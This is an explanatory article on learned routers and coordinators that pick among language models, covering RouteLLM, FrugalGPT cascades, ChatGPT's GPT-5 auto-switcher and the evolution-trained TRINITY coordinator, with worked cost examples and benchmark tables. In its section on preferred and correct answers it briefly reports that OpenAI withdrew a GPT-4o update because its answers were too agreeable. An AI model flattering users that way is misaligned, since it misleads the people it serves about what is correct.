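# Learned coordinators that route tasks among separately trained language models, compared with weight merging

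## What a coordinator does and when it can help

A learned coordinator is a small trained model that decides which of several larger language models should handle a question, or each step of a longer task. The larger models, called workers, are not changed. The coordinator only exchanges text with them, so they may belong to rival companies. Weight merging has a similar aim, but it combines the weights, or internal numbers, of several models into one new model that then answers alone. Both methods rest on the observation that language models differ in what they get right, so using each for its strengths would work better than relying on any one of them. The size of the possible gain depends mostly on the pool, which is the set of available workers, and a developer can measure it before building anything.

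### Weights, access and price

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between the network's nodes. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines, retrain it, or average its weights with those of a related model. Outsiders can do none of this with a closed model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure that may involve more than one language model, and gives out text. Outsiders therefore can't always tell which model answered them. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes one such arrangement for a leading closed model, in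 which safeguards automatically pass many queries about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models.

Software reaches a closed model through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for sending requests and receiving replies. The owner charges by the token, a small unit of text that is often a word or part of one. OpenAI and Anthropic set separate rates for input and output tokens. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. Prices also vary widely among one supplier's models. OpenAI listed its GPT-6 models at $10 and $50 for Astra, $2 and $10 for Sol, and $0.10 and $0.50 for Luna. A question of 1,000 tokens with an answer of 2,000 tokens would cost 11 cents on Astra and about a tenth of a cent on Luna. Anyone who could recognise in advance which questions Luna would answer correctly would save 99 percent on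 each of them compared with Astra, provided Luna's answers were not much longer.

Some coordinators also use hidden states, the long lists of numbers a language model computes to encode each token together with its context. A hidden state from near the end of a text can therefore carry a good deal of information about the whole text, such as what kind of problem it poses. In *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, a small language model reads the conversation, and a small added layer called a selection head turns one of that model's hidden states into a score for each worker. The design doesn't require access to the workers' internals, so closed models can take part.

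### The decision

The simplest coordinator is a router. A query goes in and the name of one worker comes out. If only accuracy matters, the router should pick the worker with the highest chance of answering correctly. If money matters too, it needs a way to trade one against the other. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, proved that, under a fixed average budget and with given estimates, the best policy picks the worker with the highest value of

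estimated quality − λ × estimated cost

where λ (lambda) is a price on cost: the amount of quality the operator will give up to save one unit of cost. Where workers tie, the policy may have to choose between them at random in order to spend exactly the budget.

Dekoninck and colleagues give an example with two workers that cost 0.9 and 1.0 per query. Their estimated qualities are 0.8 and 0.5 on mathematics, 0.5 and 0.8 on code, and 0.8 and 0.9 on general questions. Each query goes to the worker with the higher score, which is estimated quality minus λ times cost. When λ is 1, mathematics goes to the first worker (−0.1 against −0.5) and code to the second (−0.2 against −0.4), while the two tie on general questions at −0.1. When λ is halved to 0.5, general questions go to the second worker (0.40 against 0.35) because cost counts for less. Estimating quality accurately is the hard part; Dekoninck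 and colleagues found that costs are easier to approximate and that errors in them do less harm.

In Xu and colleagues' setup for tasks with several steps, the coordinator's input is the whole conversation so far, including everything the workers have produced. The coordinator converts this conversation into a hidden state, then uses the hidden state to score the possible choices of worker and role. The chosen worker adds its reply to the conversation. The system receives a reward only at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the coordinator is trained to increase the expected reward.

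A coordinator can also output a plan. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026), a review of 2,289 studies, describes coordinators that choose the next worker, its subtask, its tools and which other workers it communicates with. A full plan, called a workflow, is a sequence of subtasks, each with an assigned worker and rules for which earlier outputs that worker sees. The objective is still expected success on the task minus λ times the total cost of the calls.

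### Two workers and 100 questions

Suppose worker A solves 70 of 100 questions, worker B solves 65, and at least one of them solves 85. Those three numbers fix the rest:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 50 | 20 |
| **A wrong** | 15 | 15 |

The router's choice of worker affects the score only on the 35 questions where exactly one worker is right. On the others, both workers are right (50 questions) or both are wrong (15 questions).

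Always calling A scores 70. Tossing a coin for each question scores 67.5 on average, from the 50 safe questions plus half of the 35. A perfect chooser scores 85. This figure is the per-question best, which counts a question as solved if any worker in the pool solved it. Many papers call it the oracle. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the average, over all questions, of the highest mark (0 or 1) that any worker earned. It depends on the questions and the pool, not on the router.

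An imperfect router scores 50 plus the number of the 35 contested questions it sends to the right worker. If it routes 28 of them correctly, it scores 78. If it routes 19 correctly, it scores 69, which is better than choosing a worker by coin flip but worse than always calling A, which scores 70 because A answers 20 of the 35 correctly. So a router can learn something real about the questions and still score lower than sending every question to A.

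Now suppose B again solves 65 questions, but A also solves all of them. Sending a question to B can then at best match A, so no router can score above A's 70, however well it predicts. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, give the general rule that the possible gain over the best single worker equals the share of questions that this worker misses and some other worker solves. That share is 15 percent in the first version of the example and zero in the second. B's average score does not directly affect it. A worker that solved only 40 questions would add more than this second B if A missed ten of those 40.

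A coordinator can also save money. If B costs a tenth as much as A, a perfect chooser could send B everything except the five questions that only A solves, keeping the score of 70 at 14.5 percent of the cost of using A alone. A claim that coordination "helps" can mean a higher score or the same score for less money, and a pool of models may allow a large gain of one kind and none of the other.

### How much room real pools leave

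Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses the same rule to derive an upper limit. A policy that always returns one of the workers' own answers cannot score higher than the share of questions that at least one worker answers correctly. Chen measured this limit on 15 models from nine providers, ranging from top closed models to cheap ones. On a mix of standard benchmarks, the best single model scored 92.3 percent, while choosing the best model for each question would have scored 96.7 percent. On MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark, the scores were 85.0 and 97.0 percent. A coordinator could therefore gain up to 12 points over the best single model on MMLU-Pro, compared with 4.4 on the standard mix.

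The ceiling applies to routers, votes and cascades, but not to a coordinator whose workers correct or extend one another's drafts, because together they may reach an answer that none would have reached alone. Whether a given multi-step coordinator does this has to be tested.

Some pools leave a coordinator almost no room to improve on a single model. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), always calling one strong model scored 96.13 percent. Choosing the best of three models for each problem would have scored 97.40 percent, so even a flawless router would have gained only 1.27 points.

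A pool needs complementary errors, meaning workers that fail on different questions, but strong models have fewer of these than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Chen measured whether models succeed and fail on the same questions, rather than whether their wrong answers match, and found an average correlation of 0.46 between models from different providers on the standard mix, against 0.53 between models in one provider's family. On MMLU-Pro the difference nearly vanished (0.38 against 0.40). Using models from different providers seems to help a little.

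A real router may capture only part of the gain that perfect choice would bring. A perfect chooser has access to which answers turned out right, whereas a real router has only the question and perhaps some records of past performance. Even the best possible use of that information may fall well short of picking the best model for every question, and a trained router may fall short of that in turn. Shihab and colleagues tested eight small open-weight models on four benchmarks. Perfect choice would have added between 9.7 and 30.7 points to the best single model's score. The strongest router given only the question recovered between 7.5 and 14.4 percent of that gain. In the invented example, the same shares of the 15 available points would raise A's score from 70 to about 71 or 72.

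These models had at most about seven billion weights, far fewer than the current best models, so the exact shares may not carry over. But the pattern recurs. Across five benchmarks, Lu and colleagues found that the best of 21 routing methods still scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the per-question best. Better routing cannot close such gaps completely, because the per-question best also credits lucky answers. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) analyzes this problem for models whose answers vary from run to run.

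Adding models to the pool does not always help. *OrchSLM* (2026) studied up to seven small models. The accuracy achievable by picking the best model for each question rose with every addition, but the accuracy of the actual routing typically peaked at three or four models. Each new model brought some correct answers that the others lacked, but also added consistent support for wrong ones, which made the correct answers harder to pick out.

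### Votes, cascades, experts and merges

Several other techniques also draw on more than one model or sub-network, and the literature's vocabulary overlaps badly.

A vote sends every question to every model and returns the most common answer, so each question uses the compute of all the models. If one model is right and the others agree on a wrong answer, the vote returns the wrong answer, whereas a good router would choose the model that is right. Mai and colleagues exclude ensembles that run every model from their review because these ensembles don't select among models.

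A cascade calls a cheap model first, then a stronger one if the first answer looks inadequate. This lets it judge an actual answer, whereas a router must predict answer quality before any model has responded. However, each question passed to the stronger model incurs the cost of both calls.

A mixture-of-experts layer is part of a single network. For each token, a small gate picks a few of the layer's sub-networks, called "experts", to process it. These experts are parts of one model and normally train together, so a user can't send a question to just one of them. About half of the studies in the review by Mai and colleagues concern this kind of routing, and a reader who searches for "routing" will usually find it first.

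Weight merging combines the weights of several models into one model before any question arrives, for example by averaging them. The merged model usually takes no more compute to run than one of the original models. Merging requires access to the weights, and the standard methods also require a shared architecture. Xu and colleagues give both requirements as their reason for coordinating models instead.

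### What a coordinator learns from

A coordinator's training signal, the information it learns from, limits how good its choices can be. The four relevant kinds are human preferences, measured worker scores, success on the whole task, and success minus cost.

Human preference data comes from people who compare two answers and pick the better one. It covers requests that have no answer key, such as writing a letter or giving advice, but the answer people like may not be correct.

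To measure worker scores, a developer runs every worker on the same questions and grades the answers. The router then learns to predict each worker's score. Collecting these scores takes many model calls. The larger training set that Lu and colleagues built holds 2.8 million scores, for nine models on about 300,000 questions. Shihab and colleagues advise against the shortcut of labeling each question with a single "right" worker and training the router to name it, because several workers are often right at once, which makes the label arbitrary and teaches the router noise.

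Scoring only success on the whole task suits coordinators that act over several steps, where no one could say what score an intermediate step deserves. But each score provides little information, because a single 0 or 1 covers every choice in the run, and obtaining it requires several model calls.

The success-minus-cost signal also deducts what the run spent. Training on it encourages a coordinator to call an expensive worker only when the expected improvement exceeds the price. How often that happens depends on the λ the developers chose.

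## RouteLLM and ChatGPT's model switcher

RouteLLM is a family of routers that Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained on people's votes on chatbot answers. A router sends each query to one of two workers, a strong, expensive one or a weak, cheap one. In the main experiments, the strong worker was a November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and the weak one was the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B. The team estimated that GPT-4 cost an average of $24.70 per million tokens and Mixtral $0.24, a ratio of about 100 to 1.

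A trained predictor reads the query and estimates P, the probability that the strong worker's answer would beat the weak worker's. The operator sets a threshold α between 0 and 1. If P is at least α, the query goes to the strong worker; otherwise it goes to the weak one. Suppose four queries have P values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. With α at 0.5, the strong worker gets two queries, and with α at 0.7 it gets one. An operator who can afford GPT-4 on a quarter of queries would run the predictor on a sample of real traffic and choose α so that P is at least α for 25 percent of the sample.

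Training this predictor doesn't involve cost, so one trained router can work for any budget. The reward used to train some later coordinators does include price.

### From votes to a predictor

The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and pick a winner or declare a tie. Ong and colleagues started with 80,000 of these contests, set some aside, dropped very short prompts, and trained on the remaining comparisons, about 65,000 among 64 models. On average, each pair of models accounted for less than 0.1 percent of the votes, or fewer than 80 contests, which is far too few to learn when GPT-4 beats Mixtral.

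RouteLLM pooled the votes by grouping the models into ten tiers based on Arena score. It treated the top two tiers as "strong" and the third as "weak", and kept only the prompt and which side won. For example, a contest in which Claude 1 beat GPT-3.5 became a prompt with the label "strong won". Because the training data leaves out the answers, the predictor can only learn which prompts tend to separate better models from worse ones.

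They tried four kinds of predictor:

- Similarity-weighted ranking does no training in advance. For each new prompt it gives more weight to past votes on similar prompts, then fits a strength rating for the strong class and one for the weak class. The gap between the ratings gives P. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise results into ratings.
- Matrix factorization, a technique from recommender systems, learns a list of numbers for each model and combines it with a list that encodes the prompt. The result is a score for that model on that prompt. P depends on the strong model's score minus the weak model's: equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88.
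- BERT, an older and fairly small language model, works as an ordinary text classifier.
- Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, reads the prompt inside an instruction and predicts the outcome label as its next token.

The most expensive of the four routers, similarity-weighted ranking, cost about $39 per million requests to run, at most 0.4 percent of the cost of answering them with GPT-4.

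### What extra labels added

Ong and colleagues compared routers by the share of queries each must send to GPT-4 to close half the gap between Mixtral's score and GPT-4's. Random routing must send about 50 percent, and a useful router sends less. The comparison used MT Bench (160 open-ended questions graded by a language model), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects) and GSM8K (grade-school math problems).

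| Test | Random routing | Best router, votes only | Best router, extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench | 49.0% | 25.3% | 13.4% |
| MMLU | 50.1% | 45.0% | 35.4% |
| GSM8K | 50.0% | 53.6% | 33.6% |

When trained on votes alone, the best router halved the number of GPT-4 calls on MT Bench but barely reduced it on MMLU, and it did slightly worse than random routing on GSM8K. Results on MT Bench also depended heavily on the predictor. BERT had to send 78 percent of queries to GPT-4, which was far worse than random routing. Ong and colleagues think the larger predictors had too little data.

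To get the extra labels for MMLU, the team took about 1,500 practice questions with known answers and checked which worker got each one right. For the other two tests, they had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to chat prompts, which produced about 120,000 more labels for around $700. With these labels, the routers needed fewer GPT-4 calls in every case except the Llama router on MT Bench, where the share of calls sent to GPT-4 rose slightly, from 28.8 to 31.5 percent. The BERT router's share on the same test fell from 78 to 20 percent.

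The MMLU result is more striking because those 1,500 questions made up less than 2 percent of the training data. Ong and colleagues attribute it to how closely the training data resembled the test questions. They measured the similarity between each test question and its nearest neighbour in the training data, and found that the Arena prompts resembled MT Bench (0.61 on their scale) more than MMLU (0.48) or GSM8K (0.49). If that explanation is right, a developer gains more from a small labelled sample of its own traffic than from many votes on other people's questions.

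### Reading the reported savings

RouteLLM's headline result was a 3.66-fold cost saving at 95 percent of GPT-4's quality. That factor, 49.0 divided by 13.4, is the saving over random routing, not over sending every query to GPT-4. Compared with GPT-4 alone, the router cuts the cost further, by about 86 percent if all queries are equally long, but it also lowers the score.

The quality figure also overstates the router's contribution. GPT-4 scored 9.3 out of 10 on MT Bench, and the router scored 8.8, halfway between Mixtral's score and GPT-4's, so Mixtral must have scored about 8.3. Mixtral alone therefore reached roughly 89 percent of GPT-4's score for 1 percent of the price, and most of the 95 percent was available without any router. On the other two tests, when the target was to close half the gap between the two models, the best routers saved a factor of 1.41 (MMLU) and 1.49 (GSM8K)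 over random routing. When the target rose to 80 percent of the gap, those factors fell to 1.14 and 1.27.

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4, and RouteLLM's savings don't carry over to newer models because they depended on how often Mixtral fell short. Router training has also changed. For example, Lu and colleagues' training set has a measured score for every worker, whereas RouteLLM's labels recorded only which of two classes of model won. Later benchmarks also compare trained routers with much simpler rules.

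Some developers may no longer need to train a router. In October 2026 OpenAI opened a test version of its Decisions API, in which GPT-6 Luna picks from a list of options that the developer supplies. Model selection is among the intended uses, according to 凤凰网's *ChatGPT版Jev来了，一口气四连更* (2026), a Chinese news report. At $0.10 per million input tokens, routing a million prompts of RouteLLM's average length (95 tokens) would cost about $9.50, before counting the instructions sent with each one. RouteLLM's matrix factorization router cost $3.32 per million prompts. The Decisions API mostly saves developers the work of collecting labels. These prices don't show whether Luna picks as well as a trained router.

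### Cascades look at an answer first

Unlike RouteLLM, a cascade gets an answer from a cheaper model before deciding whether to call another. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) built cascades of three models chosen from 12 commercial ones from five providers. A small scoring model reads the question and answer and outputs a reliability score between 0 and 1. The system returns the answer if the score clears a threshold and otherwise calls the next model. An optimizer chooses the models, their order and the thresholds to maximize accuracy while keeping the average cost within a budget. The training signal is correctness on labelled examples rather than human preferences.

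On HEADLINES, a dataset that asks whether a news headline implies that the gold price went up, down, neither or none of these, the system first called GPT-J, a small open-weight model. It accepted GPT-J's answer only if the score was above 0.96. Otherwise it called J1-L, a small commercial model, and accepted its answer if the score was above 0.37. GPT-4 handled the rest. The threshold for J1-L was probably lower because rejecting its answer triggered an expensive GPT-4 call. This cascade cost a fifth as much as GPT-4 alone and was 1.5 percent more accurate. It could beat GPT-4 because GPT-4 was wrong and a given cheap model was right on about 6 percent of the headlines.

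The condition for saving money is simple. Let c be the cost of the cheap call, C the cost of the strong call, and p the share of queries that the cascade escalates. Every query pays c, and a share p also pays C, so the average cost is

c + pC

If a cheap call costs c, a strong call costs C, and the cascade escalates a fraction p of queries, its average cost per query is c + pC. This is less than C when p < 1 − c/C. With a cheap call at $0.10 and a strong one at $1.00, the cascade saves money if it escalates fewer than 90 percent of queries. It costs $0.40 per query at 30 percent and $1.05 at 95 percent, which is more than using the strong model alone.

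A router that sent the same 30 percent of queries to the strong model would cost 0.7 × $0.10 + 0.3 × $1.00 = $0.37 per query. Checking the cheap answer first therefore adds three cents per query, which is easy to justify if judging an answer is much more reliable than predicting its quality. The extra cost rises quickly as the two workers get closer in price. With a cheap call at $0.50, the break-even escalation rate drops to 50 percent.

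Real cascades are less favourable than the formula suggests for three reasons. First, escalated queries are usually the hard ones, which tend to get long answers. If the strong model's answers to these queries cost $1.50 on average, the 30 percent cascade costs $0.55. Second, the user waits for both calls when a query is escalated, which is why Ong and colleagues preferred a router. Third, some later methods buy several cheap answers per query. *Agreement-Based Cascading*, as *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) summarizes it, needs no trained scorer and escalates when several models' responses disagree. It can also use repeated responses from one small model. Five samples at $0.10 each bring the cheap stage to $0.50, and the break-even rate is again 50 percent.

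This arithmetic doesn't measure quality. A cascade that never escalated would cost $0.10 and return all the cheap model's mistakes. If the cheap model fails on 40 percent of queries, even a perfect scorer has to escalate all of those, so the cost can't go below $0.50 without returning some of its wrong answers.

The formula also helps interpret FrugalGPT's best-known result, a cost reduction of up to 98 percent. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that this figure and the 80 percent saving in the HEADLINES example come from different settings of the same system. The 98 percent setting only matches the best single model's accuracy, while the 80 percent setting improves accuracy. Chen and colleagues obtained the 98 percent only on HEADLINES, where the cost fell from $33.10 to $0.60. Since pC can't exceed the total cost, GPT-4 can have received at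 most about 2 percent of the queries, if they were of similar length, so cheaper models were nearly sufficient for that task. The saving was 73 percent on a legal dataset and 59 percent on reading comprehension. Chen and colleagues caution that the method needs labelled examples similar to the queries it will face, and that the savings outweigh the cost of learning the cascade only if there are enough queries.

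### The router inside ChatGPT

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a system of several models. OpenAI described a fast model that answered most questions, a slower "thinking" model that reasoned at length before answering, and a router that chose between them in real time. The router mostly decided how much computing to use on each question. Because all the models were OpenAI's, it did not combine the strengths of rival companies' models.

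The router chose a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI said it trained the router continuously on signals including when users switched models, how often they preferred each response, and measured correctness. Smaller versions of the models took over once a user reached a usage limit. In its system card, a technical document released at launch, OpenAI said it planned to fold these abilities into a single model "in the near future". *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that OpenAI did not publish the router's design. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much weight correctness had relative to the two behavioural signals.

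The day after GPT-5's launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the automatic switcher had broken and been out of service for much of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained of degraded performance and that many critics blamed the router. Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model. Within about a week, according to VentureBeat, OpenAI had put GPT-4o back in every paying user's menu and added a setting, on by default, that restored three other earlier models. It also let people choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reported that Altman expected most users to want Auto.

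Over the following year OpenAI gradually withdrew the automatic choice:

- On December 11, 2025 it ended automatic switching to the reasoning model for users of the free plan and the low-cost Go plan, whose questions then went to GPT-5.2 Instant by default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* gives the suspected motive in its headline.
- In March 2026 it moved Auto out of the main menu for paying users and into a configuration panel, under the name "Auto-switch to Thinking", according to a copy of the announcement in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026).
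- On September 14, 2026 it retired automatic switching for the Plus and Pro plans worldwide, except for safety purposes, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record.

By the end of October 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers set the level of thinking with a slider, while free and Go users could select a "Think" option for harder questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists GPT-6 Sol as the model for every slider level from Instant to Extra High; only the Pro level uses the larger Astra. OpenAI thus seems to have come close to its 2025 plan of a single model, and much of what the router used to decide is now a setting on that model. Some choices are still automatic. Business customers can turn on a feature that adds thinking when a question seems to need it, and ChatGPT may switch users to another model when they exhaust an allowance.

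The withdrawal shows that users can dislike a router for reasons that accuracy benchmarks don't measure, including that they notice when the model behind their conversation changes. It doesn't prove that the router routed prompts badly. OpenAI has published no comparison of answer quality with and without the router, and cost, the launch-day fault and users' wish for control could each explain a good part of the withdrawal.

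### Preferred answers and correct answers

The weakness of preference data is clearest when voters can't judge whether an answer is correct. A visitor who asks for a proof may vote for the clearer of two answers without spotting the error in it. Such votes may explain RouteLLM's near-random results on MMLU and GSM8K, but Ong and colleagues blame unfamiliar question types. Adding GPT-4's ratings of chat answers improved the GSM8K results. Those ratings are also preferences rather than checks against an answer key, so human votes that covered more mathematics might have worked too.

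OpenAI's changes to its models offer more direct evidence that what users like can differ from what serves them. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because its answers were too agreeable. In January 2026 it reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time at two settings because users preferred faster responses. OpenAI describes such changes as a balance between quality and speed. A router trained on the same preferences would tend to favor the fast model, even on some questions where the slow model is right more often.

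A user's switch between models is harder to interpret than an Arena vote. A user who changes from the thinking model to the fast one may have received more reasoning than the question needed, or may be impatient. Users don't switch when they believe a confident wrong answer. Arena voters see two answers side by side, but a ChatGPT user normally sees only the chosen model's answer, so the log doesn't show how the other model would have answered. Measured correctness would solve some of these problems, but only for questions with checkable answers.

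Routing on the probability of a win also ignores how much the win is worth. Suppose the strong worker wins 60 percent of votes on requests for letters because its phrasing is a little nicer. On tax calculations it wins 30 percent and ties the rest, but every win is a correct sum against a wrong one. With α at 0.5, the router sends the letters to the strong worker and the tax questions to the weak one. A router that predicted correctness would predict a 30-point gain from using the strong worker on the tax questions and would probably do the reverse. The rule from Dekoninck and colleagues, estimated quality minus λ times cost, avoids the error because it uses the size of the quality difference.

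### Old votes and new models

Ong and colleagues tested whether their routers still worked with different models. Without retraining the routers, they replaced GPT-4 and Mixtral with Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, and then with the 70-billion- and 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1. None of these models appeared in the training data. To close 80 percent of the performance gap between Sonnet and Opus, the best router needed to send 36 percent of queries to Opus, compared with 72 percent for random routing. For the Llama pair, the figures were 29 and 76 percent. These strong results suggest that the predictor had learned something general about which prompts are demanding.

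The test is narrow, however. It used only the 160 questions of MT Bench, the benchmark on which RouteLLM did best, and the new pairs were close in date to the old ones. The router's only input is the query, so its scores don't change when the cheap model improves. If the weak models of 2023 usually failed at algebra, for example, algebra prompts might get a P of 0.8. If the operator then installs a new cheap model that solves nearly all of them, the router still sends algebra to the strong model at a hundred times the price. Raising α would reduce expensive calls, but the algebra prompts would still rank above prompts on which the new cheap model fails.

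Workers now change much faster than this kind of data accumulates. OpenAI retired GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking from ChatGPT in February 2026, about six months after launch, so any preferences users had expressed between them concerned a choice that no longer existed. One solution is continuous retraining, which OpenAI described. For a developer without ChatGPT's traffic, the MMLU experiment suggests a cheaper option of running the new workers on about a thousand representative questions, grading the answers, and adding those labels to the old votes.

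## TRINITY, a very small coordinator trained by evolution

TRINITY makes up to five choices per query and learns only from whether the final answer was right, whereas RouteLLM makes one choice and learns from votes on single answers. Xu and colleagues released TRINITY in December 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Its pool has seven workers: three closed models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) and four open-weight entries (Gemma 3 27B, a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek R1, and Qwen3-32B twice, with and without reasoning). An evolutionary algorithm trains the coordinator, adjusting fewer than 20,000 numbers by trying random variations and averaging the best ones.

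### One query, turn by turn

The coordinator's core is Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight language model with about 0.6 billion weights. Suppose a user asks how a machine's value depreciates over several years. Each turn then has five steps:

1. Qwen3-0.6B reads the transcript, which at first holds only the question.
2. The system takes the hidden state of the second-to-last token, a list of 1,024 numbers.
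3. The selection head multiplies this list by a table of 10 rows and 1,024 columns. The result is ten scores, seven for the workers and three for the roles.
4. A formula called softmax turns each group of scores into probabilities. A worker that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to get the turn.
5. The system sends the transcript to the chosen worker with a prompt for the chosen role, and adds the reply to the transcript.

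The three roles are thinker, solver and verifier. A thinker plans, splits up the problem or criticises earlier work, and may propose the next role. A solver does the calculation or writes the code. A verifier checks the current solution and returns either ACCEPT or REVISE, with an optional diagnosis. Xu and colleagues call the solver "Worker" in the paper and "solver" in their code. The second name avoids confusion with the workers in the pool. In their depreciation example, a thinker breaks the problem down, a solver works out the figures, and a verifier checks them and looks for edge cases. The run ends when a verifier accepts the solution or after five turns.

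Qwen3-0.6B never answers the user. In the released version, it generates no text, as nshkrdotcom documents in *TRINITY Coordinator*, a port of that version to another programming language. A routing decision therefore requires one pass of the small model over the transcript.

When Xu and colleagues used the hidden state of the last token instead of the second-to-last, the average score over four benchmarks fell from 70.4 to 64.7 percent, a larger drop than removing the roles caused. The last token is often just an end-of-text marker, and its hidden state contains less information about the content.

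The head scores workers and roles separately, which keeps it small because it needs ten rows instead of one for each of the 21 combinations. As a result, the probability of each role on a given turn doesn't depend on which worker is chosen. The head can still favour GPT-5 as solver and Gemini as verifier, but only on different turns, when the transcript has changed.

### The 19,456 trained numbers

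The head accounts for 1,024 × 10 = 10,240 of the trained parameters. The other 9,216 adjust Qwen3-0.6B through singular-value fine-tuning, a method that Sun, Cetin and Tang (2025) introduced in *Transformer-Squared*.

A weight matrix W turns an input list x into an output list. Any such matrix splits into independent components:

Wx = s₁u₁(v₁·x) + s₂u₂(v₂·x) + …

Each component measures how far the input points in one direction (v), multiplies the result by a strength (s, the singular value), and outputs it along another direction (u). Singular-value fine-tuning keeps the directions fixed and learns one multiplier for each strength. If a matrix has strengths 4 and 1, multipliers of 0.5 and 2 make them both 2. The method can strengthen or weaken the network's existing abilities, but it can't add new directions.

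A 1,024-by-1,024 matrix has about a million weights but only 1,024 strengths. TRINITY adjusts nine matrices with 1,024 strengths each, which gives the 9,216. The total of 19,456 is about 0.003 percent of the size of Qwen3-0.6B. Removing the multipliers lowered the average score by 2.6 points.

### How the evolution works

The algorithm is sep-CMA-ES, short for separable covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It treats the coordinator as a black box: numbers go in and a success rate comes out. It keeps a current value m for every trained number, an individual spread d for each, and one overall step size σ. In each iteration it draws 32 candidate coordinators,

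candidate = m + σ × d × z

where z is a fresh list of random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the multiplication goes entry by entry. Each candidate attempts 16 complete tasks, and its score is the share it gets right. The algorithm ranks the candidates and moves m towards a weighted average of the best:

new m = m + σ × d × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …)

Here z₁ belongs to the best candidate, z₂ to the next, and the weights w fall with rank and add up to 1. The spreads then change too. Leaving out a term that keeps track of recent moves, the rule is

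new d² = (1 − c) × d² + c × d² × (w₁z₁² + w₂z₂² + …)

where c is a small learning rate. A number gets a wider spread if the winners had unusually large deviations in it, and a narrower one if they stayed close to m. The overall step size grows when successive moves point the same way and shrinks when they cancel out.

As an example, suppose a single trained number has m = 0.20, d = 0.10 and σ = 1. Four candidates with sampled z values of 1.0, 0.4, −0.5 and −1.2 solve 11, 9, 6 and 4 of their 16 tasks. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the best two, the average z is 0.76, so m moves to 0.276. The weighted average of the squares is 0.664, which is below 1, so the spread shrinks. If c is 0.1, far larger than in a real run of this size, the spread falls from 0.100 to about 0.098.

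The original CMA-ES also learns how each number should vary together with every other. For 19,456 numbers, that requires a table with about 189 million distinct entries. The separable version keeps only the 19,456 entries on the diagonal. According to *Diagonal Acceleration for Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategies* (2019), this makes the algorithm faster and allows larger learning rates, but it makes the search inefficient when the numbers depend strongly on one another.

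### What training costs

With 32 candidates and 16 tasks each, one iteration takes 512 complete runs. Sixty iterations take 30,720. The released coordinator comes from iteration 60, judging by the file that *OpenFugu*, an independent reimplementation, downloads. (The population size follows from a standard formula, 4 + 3 ln n rounded up, which gives 32 for n = 10,000. Counting all 19,456 numbers would give 34.)

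A score from sixteen tasks is noisy. A candidate with a true success rate of 70 percent will often score 11 points higher or lower by luck, so the ranking of two similar candidates is unreliable. Averaging several of the best candidates reduces the effect of this noise, and small moves in roughly the right direction add up over 60 rounds.

The obvious alternative is to work out the right choice for each question and train the coordinator to copy it. For a single choice of worker, Xu and colleagues ran all 7 workers on about 7,000 questions 3 times each, which took 147,000 queries. Extending this to five turns multiplies the number of possible sequences by 7⁴ = 2,401 for the workers on the four extra turns, and by 3⁵ = 243 for the choice among three roles on all five turns. The combined factor is 583,443, so the same method would take about 86 billion queries.

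That rules out labelling every possible path, but a developer could instead sample some runs, keep those that ended in a correct answer, and train the coordinator to imitate them. Xu and colleagues' estimate doesn't cover this option. Evolution's 30,720 runs, at up to five calls each, can take as many as 153,600 worker calls. That is slightly more than the single-step labels took, but evolution uses those calls to train the roles and the later turns as well.

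### Evolution against other training methods

Xu and colleagues compared four ways of training the coordinator, using MMLU, LiveCodeBench (programming problems), MATH500 (competition mathematics) and RLPR (reasoning questions from many fields) as benchmarks. The scores are percentages, and the averages are calculated from them.

| Training method | LiveCodeBench | MATH500 | MMLU | RLPR | Average |
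|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 25.3 | 45.9 | 50.0 | 26.6 | 37.0 |
| Random search | 37.4 | 79.4 | 89.7 | 34.5 | 60.3 |
| Supervised | 59.2 | 78.6 | 90.6 | 36.0 | 66.1 |
| sep-CMA-ES | 61.5 | 88.0 | 91.6 | 40.1 | 70.3 |

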